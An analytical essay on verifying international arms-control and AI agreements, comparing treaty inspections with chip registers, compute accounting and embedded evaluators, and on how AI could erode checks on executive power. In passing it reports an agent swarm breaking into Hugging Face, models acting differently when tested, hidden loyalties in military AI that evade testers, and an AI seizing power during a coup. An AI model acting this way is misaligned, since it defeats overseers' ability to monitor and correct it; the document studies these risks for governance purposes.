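Nearly every technology is dual-use to some degree, yet governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explain much of the difference with two variables.

The first, called "distinguishability", is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need closer access.

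The second variable, "integration", is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear plants are fairly isolated from other industries and military bases, so an inspector there learns little about anything else. Inspecting a widely used technology gives inspectors many more chances to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. Inspectors then need to see a lot, but governments can't safely show them that much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

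| Technology | How easily outsiders can tell the uses apart | How widely it is used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Poorly; the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs | Narrowly, by both armed forces and industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Poorly; many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses | Narrowly by armed forces, very widely by industry | Treaty with inspections that protect trade secrets |
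| Biological, since 1953 | Poorly; medicine and weapons can need the same germs and equipment | Widely | Treaty without inspections |
| Advanced AI | Very poorly; the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes | Widely, and spreading | No treaty; Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail |

They test the theory on 24 military technologies, five of which spent some or all of the period studied in the dead zone. The BWC is the only arms control agreement they find there, and they count it as support for the theory because compliance can't be verified. That is reasonable if the theory is about effective agreements, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because a treaty in the dead zone counts against the theory only if it includes inspections.

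The theory also does not fully explain why it treats chemistry and biology differently. Vaynman and Volpe say that specialised military units handle both kinds of weapon and that both civilian industries are ubiquitous, yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology outside it. Quantity may be part of the explanation, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, whereas someone can grow a new stock of germs from a small sample. AI is closer to biology in this respect, because someone who steals one copy of a model can make thousands more.

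A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted inspections to distinguish them. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, separately from the improvement in satellites. In space technology, by contrast, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

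Governments could try to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI by keeping military models in separate data centres and declaring which data centres those are. This would help distinguish military from civilian hardware but would do little to distinguish the models, because an army could copy a civilian model onto its own machines within minutes.

### Could better monitoring rescue an AI treaty?

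Vaynman and Volpe's prediction for AI is an extrapolation. They left technologies that mainly improve other weapons out of their sample, and they describe AI as a technology of this kind. They also assumed that monitoring methods stay the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think new methods could let inspectors check large AI projects without learning their secrets. They propose six overlapping methods:

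- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. Until they do, a determined government could probably evade the three technical methods. The other three could start sooner, though their effectiveness is uncertain. A defector exposed Biopreparat, for example, but only after thousands of his colleagues had kept quiet for well over a decade.

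Even if the technical methods worked, they would suit some rules better than others. Inspectors could count chips to confirm which model a data centre had trained, and they could check whether it had passed an agreed safety test, but they couldn't confirm that nobody would later use it to plan a war. This weakens the case that all AI agreements are hopeless, but it doesn't solve the problem of verifying a purpose.

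### A ban on AI control of nuclear launch

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. Other countries can often see the effects of forbidden behaviour, but only after the damage is done. Such late detection might be acceptable for a ban on AI cyberattacks against hospitals, since the victims could supply evidence. It is much less acceptable for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because the first visible violation could be a nuclear strike.

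Suppose the nine nuclear-armed countries promised that no AI system would launch a nuclear weapon without a human order. They could keep developing AI for every other purpose, so they would give up little. But checking the promise would require inspecting the software that controls their nuclear forces, which is among their most closely guarded secrets. An inspector who understood that software might also learn how to disable it, and a government could replace it as soon as the inspector left. The United States and China have both made statements on human control of AI, but neither has offered the other a way to check compliance.

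A ban would also be difficult to word. An AI system might warn a president that missiles are on their way and recommend retaliation within seven minutes. If the president just follows the recommendation, the AI has made most of the decision even though a human gave the order. A useful ban would need to cover warning systems too, perhaps by requiring confirmation from a source that doesn't rely on AI.

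Such a ban could still be useful. Leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, much as Nixon had his own reasons for giving up germ weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to officers in a bunker. A treaty could help preserve such restraint under a less cautious government by giving officers and engineers grounds to object and legislators a reason to write the rule into national law.

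Governments would be most tempted to break the ban if they feared a surprise attack that would kill everyone able to order retaliation. An automatic system deters such an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so governments have less to gain from cheating in secret than they did with germ weapons. But they don't always follow this logic. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, even though disclosing it would have made it a better deterrent.

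### Do norms work when cheating is secret?

Guterres credits the BWC with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. No government today openly defends having germ weapons, and even the Soviet Union took great care to hide its programme, which suggests that it expected exposure to harm it. Sceptics can answer that the Soviet Union built the weapons anyway. They can also argue that governments have rarely used germ weapons because the weapons are unpredictable and might infect the attacker's own troops. Both explanations are probably partly right, and we cannot cleanly separate their effects using the historical record.

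The inspection formula from the test ban talks helps show when a norm might be enough. Let *n* be the cost to a government of breaking its word even if nobody abroad finds out, such as resistance from its own officials. Compliance then pays when

*p* ≥ (*g* − *n* − *b*) / (*g* + *c*),

where *p* is the chance of detection, *g* the gain from undetected cheating, *b* the value of mutual restraint and *c* the loss if caught. As before, let *b* be 2 and *c* be 6, and suppose *n* is 5.

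| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed without a norm | Detection needed with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38% | None |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 100 | 92% | 88% |

In this example, the norm can replace inspections when cheating brings a small gain, but it hardly matters when the gain is very large. Nixon saw little to gain from germ weapons and Soviet planners saw more, which may be why the treaty restrained the United States but not the Soviet Union. Most governments probably have little to gain from automatic nuclear launch. A decisive lead in AI would be a very large gain, so an unverified promise not to pursue it would deserve little trust.

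Norms may also weaken as AI improves. They are hard to break partly because some of the people needed to do the work will refuse and others may talk, as Pasechnik did. A secret programme that relied mostly on AI systems to do its research would need far fewer people.

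## Inspection under the INF and START treaties and the monitoring of data centres

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 partly because the convention did not provide for inspectors. In 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory. The INF Treaty and the START treaties that followed gave each side more access to the other's weapons than any earlier agreement. Many ideas for monitoring AI data centres resemble methods that these treaties used.

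### How to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists in the summer of 1988, when American teams visited more than a hundred Soviet sites. Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

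The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one. This ban was particularly hard to verify because the two missiles' first stages looked much the same from outside. A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, had made the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which left in a sealed canister large enough to hide an SS-20.

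Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and watched the gates day and night. They couldn't enter the factory, but they measured vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20 and X-rayed canisters to check the size of the missile inside. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Utah. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent out several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them, because they objected to how the new scanner would be used. The two governments settled the dispute later that year.

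At missile bases, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell missiles with three warheads from missiles with one. The two kinds give off neutrons in different patterns, so a reading taken outside the canister could identify the missile without revealing how its warheads worked. This came close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal of an inspection that reveals only whether a country is complying. But it was possible only because a simple instrument could measure the difference between the missiles, and no equally simple test yet exists for telling a permitted AI training run from a forbidden one.

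The two sides used satellites for much of the remaining verification. As under the ABM Treaty, neither side was allowed to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. The United States could also ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters at a base and leave the missiles in view.

### Counting what each side may keep

START I was harder to verify than the INF Treaty because both sides kept thousands of weapons. Finding a single SS-20 after 1991 would have proved a violation of the INF Treaty, but finding a long-range missile did not prove a violation of START I unless inspectors knew how many others there were.

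| | INF Treaty (1987) | START I (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads |
| Data shared | Numbers and locations | Numbers, locations and recordings of flight tests | Numbers, locations and an identifier for each missile and bomber |
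| Visits | 10 to 20 a year at short notice | Twelve kinds of inspection | Up to 18 a year |
| Inspectors living at factories | Yes | Yes | No |
| How it ended | US withdrew in August 2019 | Expired in December 2009 | Expired in February 2026 |

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, while New START counted the actual warheads. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and checked its identifier against the shared database. The crew then covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the covers.

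The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as its negotiators had planned, but its ban remained in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty prohibited. American intelligence had found the evidence without inspectors, but neither side still had the right to visit the other's sites to settle the dispute. Russia denied the charge and made counter-accusations, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement should keep its inspections for at least as long as its limits are in force.

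New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. By then the two sides had carried out 328. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over Western support for Ukraine, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but the two governments had no agreement in place when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The inspections had worked well technically, which supports Panda and McKeon's view that politics is usually the bigger obstacle.

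Four of the five conditions favoured these treaties. Governments held the missiles, which were large enough to count and changed slowly, and by the late 1980s neither side expected a lasting victory. The fifth condition, the need for citizens' cooperation, mattered less, although protests against the missiles in Western Europe pressured governments there.

### From missiles to chips

An AI agreement could start with the same kind of list. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate how soon governments could use various ways of checking each other's chips. They assume that both governments strongly want an agreement and that a well-funded state might try to cheat.

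| Treaty practice | AI equivalent | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| List of missiles with identifiers | Register of AI chips with serial numbers and owners | Feasible for new chips; existing ones must first be found |
| Declared bases | Declared data centres | Feasible now |
| Visits to bases | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Feasible now, if governments allow access |
| Flight-test recordings | Records of each chip's work, with samples run again | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
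| Watching what leaves the factory | Limits on the data passing in and out of a group of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Neutron detectors | Secure processors that report what a chip is doing | One version might take under two years to design and test |

A chip register would be useful even if inspectors could check only a small part of it. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 1% of them. Inspectors who choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country moves only 0.1%, they need to ask for about 3,000 to have the same chance. A register can't reveal chips that nobody declared, so Scher and Thiergart want monitoring to begin at chip factories.

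A fixed number of inspections is less likely to reach a site that is breaking the rules when there are more sites. New START's 18 yearly inspections covered about 35 Russian sites. If one site had been breaking the rules and inspectors had visited different sites at random, they would have had about a 51% chance of reaching it within a year. The chance would be 3.6% with 18 visits to 500 data centres. Governments could allow more visits or use cameras and sensors for some of the monitoring. Having fewer data centres would also help.

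Chips might also report their own location. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think this method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

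### Accounting for the time

Finding the chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre records all its work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden run.

A data centre with 32,000 chips provides about 280 million chip-hours a year. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 69 million of them, so inspectors could rule out such a run by accounting for a little over three-quarters of the chips' time. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would be safer in theory, but inspectors would have to account for about 99.75% of that time, which leaves almost no room for gaps in the records.

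Inspectors could verify part of a record by repeating some of the work on other machines and comparing the results. Finding a place to do this would be hard, because each country would fear that the other had tampered with the equipment or was copying its methods. Monitoring power use would reveal less sensitive information, but a determined state could probably disguise its use. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might exchange data freely within the group but send out only enough to answer users' questions. Training a large model across many such groups would be very slow, and inspectors wouldn't need to read any code.

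Their most promising device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records samples of its memory and destroys itself if someone opens the case. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. But according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues, much of the other equipment inspectors would need was still unbuilt or untested in 2025.

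Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification recommends that governments start engineering work early and also build an incomplete inspection system, with enough legal authority and experience to close the gaps quickly if they later want a stronger agreement. This advice fits the history of Votkinsk, where the first American inspectors began work with little more than measuring equipment and the X-ray machine arrived later. A government that waits for perfect technology before visiting any data centres will have no trained inspectors when it needs them.

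### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

In November 2025 four researchers at MIRI published a much more ambitious plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt by one country would achieve little. If the United States stopped alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months.

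The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit to train, respectively, so the agreement would prevent companies from training models like these again. People could keep using existing models.

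The most important rule would bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. The rule would therefore make a banned run very slow for any one small owner, but not for someone who secretly combined many small clusters. It would also affect many universities and ordinary businesses.

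Gathering chips into fewer places would make inspection much easier. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant chips might make it possible to visit less often and permit more kinds of work.

Scher and colleagues connect their draft to existing agreements. The closest precedents support parts of the draft, but each required less of governments or had weaker results.

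| Part of the draft | Nearest precedent | Where the precedent is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips kept in monitored facilities | START I confined parked mobile missiles to small declared areas | It covered a few hundred military launchers with no civilian use |
| Continuous access to the chips | Inspectors living at Votkinsk | They stayed outside the factory |
| Challenge inspections of suspicious sites | Chemical Weapons Convention | No member had requested one by July 2025 |
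| Bans on some AI research | Biological Weapons Convention | It bans developing weapons but does not expressly ban research |
| Sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects if needed | Sanctions and sabotage against Iran's nuclear programme | Iran was much weaker than the countries that opposed it |

START I is the best precedent for the rule on chips. A mobile missile can be hidden almost anywhere, so the treaty limited each parking area to five square kilometres and ten launchers. Missiles could leave for exercises, but the rest of the time inspectors and satellite analysts knew where to look for them. The Soviet army could obey without changing how anyone outside it worked. A similar rule for AI would require governments to find and move millions of chips that private companies bought legally.

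The research ban has the weakest precedent. Scher and colleagues' proposal needs it because training keeps getting more efficient, and they would enforce it through interviews and whistleblowers. A new training method may be a few pages of mathematics, so inspectors have nothing to count. The ban would also prohibit the work of the researchers who best understand which ideas are dangerous.

Sanctions might work against a small country that refused to join, but much less well against the United States or China, on which the whole plan depends. Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will doesn't exist. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that further advances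 in AI could make it less so. Their plan makes most sense to people who share their view of the risk, but even for those who don't, the first steps, such as recording chip sales, are useful by themselves and would require governments to give up much less.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI down without stopping it, to give companies more time to make their models safe. He argues for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

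Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would hinder this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The parts need not happen in that order.

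More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

The case for placing evaluators inside a company is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also do harm while a company is using them internally, and they may behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Apollo's business is testing models, and it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if this argument is accepted, but the argument seems right.

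Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. The treaty inspectors at Votkinsk offer another comparison.

| | Inspectors at Votkinsk | Bank supervisors | Evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | The rival government | The bank's own government | Organisations that Anthropic has chosen |
| What gives them access | A treaty | The law | The company's agreement |
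| What they see | Missiles and vehicles leaving the plant | Records, systems and staff | Internal tools, models and staff |
| What they can do | Report a violation to their government | Order changes and impose penalties | Publish findings, with some redactions |

The inspectors at Votkinsk saw very little, but the factory could not choose them, pay them or send them home. Evaluators at Anthropic see far more and have much less power. Bank supervisors have both access and power but still miss things. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on a set of trades in 2012 while about a hundred supervisors were working inside the bank.

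### What companies have done since September

Other company leaders responded quickly to Amodei's essay. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, with each expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it says that pooled or government money would be better. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's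 coding tool. Paying an evaluator does not necessarily compromise its independence. American banks, for example, pay fees towards their own supervision. A company's ability to choose who judges it is more worrying. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a supervisor widely seen as more lenient by changing its bank's charter.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, but it can't veto their conclusions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). This improved on older terms that let Anthropic block an entire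 review. A METR review published five days after the announcement still followed those older terms, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the first results under the new terms. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But readers can't check its reasoning, whereas an American inspector at Votkinsk could send every measurement back to Washington.

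SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The last point is the most serious, because Anthropic could end the arrangement just when it mattered.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that one of its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR can only publish such a finding and hope that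 someone else will apply pressure, whereas a bank supervisor who reached a similar one could order the bank to act.

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord asks each company that trains advanced models for four layers of control:

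- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It calls for an outside evaluator but doesn't specify that the evaluator should work inside the company, so a signatory could comply with something much weaker than Amodei's proposal. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, but that many people doubt the science of testing and the evaluators' independence.

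State law may go further than the accord. From January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries (MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Companies will still choose their auditors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is his main disagreement with Scher and colleagues, who think that nothing less than a halt is safe. To verify a halt, inspectors would have to find chips and rule out large training runs. Pacing lets those runs continue,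 so someone has to judge whether a company has done enough safety work before the next one, which is a much less precise question.

### Who would trust whose inspectors?

China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company. It would want to send its own people, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. But a Chinese official with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn many of the company's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic would not agree to that access.

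A workable agreement might therefore use both kinds of inspector. Evaluators answerable to each country's government could work inside its companies and judge their models. Foreign inspectors could have a role closer to that of the inspectors at Votkinsk, checking chip registers, counting hardware and reading agreed instruments without seeing the models. They would have to take the domestic evaluators' judgments partly on trust, but they could check whether those judgments were consistent with the computing records.

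Panda and McKeon advise governments to agree on definitions and begin the technical work early. For AI, the definitions will be difficult. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents needs a formula for comparing chips that are good at different tasks. For a limit on training, negotiators have to decide whether it includes a model that keeps learning while people use it, and how to count a model that two companies train in turn. START's negotiators spent years on comparable questions.

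The technical work can also start before a treaty exists. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods of estimating the size of a blast. The experiment helped the two countries agree on inspection rules for a 1974 treaty that neither had yet ratified, and both ratified it in 1990. Washington and Beijing could do something similar with one small data centre each, using old chips and a model that is already public. Engineers could install the proposed monitoring equipment, try to fool it and check how much sensitive information it revealed, without putting a current model at risk.

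## The separation of powers when AI can replace officials

An AI treaty that leaves each government to police its own companies also needs something to restrain the government. In a democracy, that restraint comes from courts, legislatures and officials who can refuse to carry out an order. This arrangement relies most on the last of the five conditions, that rulers need the cooperation of many people.

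### Madison's mechanism

James Madison gave the best-known account of this restraint in Federalist 51, a February 1788 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He didn't expect written limits on power to hold by themselves. He wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that the people in each branch should have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches.

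A president can veto a bill, and Congress can refuse to fund a president's plans. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important, so the senator's ambition helps protect the Senate. Madison also wanted each branch to have little control over the others' appointments and pay, because an official who depends on a rival branch for a salary can't easily resist it. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, which was one reason to split it into two houses.

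Political parties have weakened this mechanism. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch. Congress therefore checks a president much more when the opposing party controls it.

### Orders pass through people

In addition to the written checks, a president faces an unwritten one, because an order has to pass through many people, any of whom may refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist.

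In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and remove the people inside before enough members had gathered. Yoon denied this. Kwak said he thought the order was illegal and did not pass it on. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Members climbed over the fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law.

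The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. The constitutional check worked only because the soldiers and police gave legislators time to vote.

Refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, so the third-ranking official in the department dismissed him. But the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

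If an illegal order needs 20 officers and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only two officers, the chance falls to 19%. This calculation is rough, because real officers influence one another and one refusal may not be enough to stop the order, but with fewer people there are still fewer chances for someone to object. Replacing the officers with 20 copies of one AI model would not restore those chances, because the copies would probably all make the same decision.

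### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could greatly increase the power of American presidents without any change to the Constitution. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, describes five mechanisms and thinks that today's AI, or AI likely within a few years, is good enough for all of them.

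*Emergency powers.* Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, although the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. Rozenshtein argues that emergencies used to be rare and temporary, whereas AI-assisted attacks on power grids and banks might never stop. A president could respond to one attack by monitoring all network traffic, then leave the monitoring in place afterwards. Rozenshtein notes that more than 40 declared national emergencies are already in force, which weakens his claim that emergencies used to be temporary but supports his worry that presidents keep the powers they gain.

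*Perfect enforcement.* The government has never had enough staff to enforce every law, so police and prosecutors choose which cases to pursue. AI could find every visa overstay and every minor tax violation. A president could argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully permits or even requires punishing them all. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore trivial cases, so full enforcement would make the same laws much harsher.

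The government may be less likely to enforce every law than Rozenshtein suggests, because judges would still have to hear the cases and voters would hate the results. Selective enforcement seems more dangerous, since a president can choose whom to charge if AI can find an offence by almost anyone.

*Information dominance.* The First Amendment limits government censorship but not the government's own speech. With AI, the government could send each voter a different message at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a worried parent reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads that it violates due process. Leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, has already built a system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes tailored replies. It is unclear how many people such messages would persuade, especially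 if the president's opponents used the same tools.

The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, operating inside a national security system that is already secret. In Rozenshtein's example, American software detects an intrusion into the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. and counterattacks. Within three minutes it has disrupted the other country's air defences. A military officer learns of this at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from CNN. In this example, power has moved to whoever wrote the software's instructions beforehand rather than to the president, who had no part in the decision.

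Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory believe that the Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but one person can't supervise nearly three million employees. Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

AI could make close presidential control of agencies practical. Agencies could train a model on a president's speeches and orders, then use it to check every memo. The model could also supply presidential opinions on matters the president had never considered, such as permits for building on wetlands. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 in 2025 for a simpler task, sorting federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. Anyone can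 download Llama 2, so Meta could not have refused to provide it.

Rozenshtein thinks central control matters most because it determines how a president uses all the other powers. It also removes the unwritten check most directly. Its defenders can reply that the whole country elects the president but not the civil servants who stall. They have a point, since officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. But the officers in Seoul were resisting an order to stop an elected legislature from voting, and a system that prevented officials from obstructing lawful policies would probably prevent that kind of resistance too.

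### A coup with very few people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that everyone who has seized power illegally has needed helpers, and that this need protects democracies. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove that need, so a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power in an established democracy.

They describe several ways to seize power with AI. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI project could give military robots a secret loyalty that testers would miss and that would take effect only during the coup. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers until nobody was strong enough to stop them.

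South Korean prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police in Yoon's operation. A president whose drones could surround a parliament would not need a commander like Kwak to pass on the order.

The weakest premise is that AI will replace both the people who would carry out a coup and those who could stop it. A leader with a loyal AI staff and a few thousand drones would still face a human army. Replacing most of that army would take years of visible manufacturing, which would give generals and legislators time to object.

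However, a plotter may not need to outfight the army. In a 2014 book on military coups, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, to avoid fighting one another. A small force that took over the broadcasters, the telephone network and a few buildings within an hour might persuade an intact army that resistance was pointless, and AI would be well suited to creating that impression. It is therefore doubtful that AI could replace an army in the next few years, but it could more plausibly help a plotter confuse one.

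The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters could not easily use people to control it, so a coup meant to put one person in power might put the AI in power instead. This risk should deter a careful plotter, though people who attempt coups are not always careful.

### Who checks the companies?

Madison wrote about governments, but private companies control the leading AI models. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship. A company could become too powerful to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could pursue its own goals and be impossible to stop. Hall, a political economist, thinks people confuse these dangers and so propose the wrong remedies.

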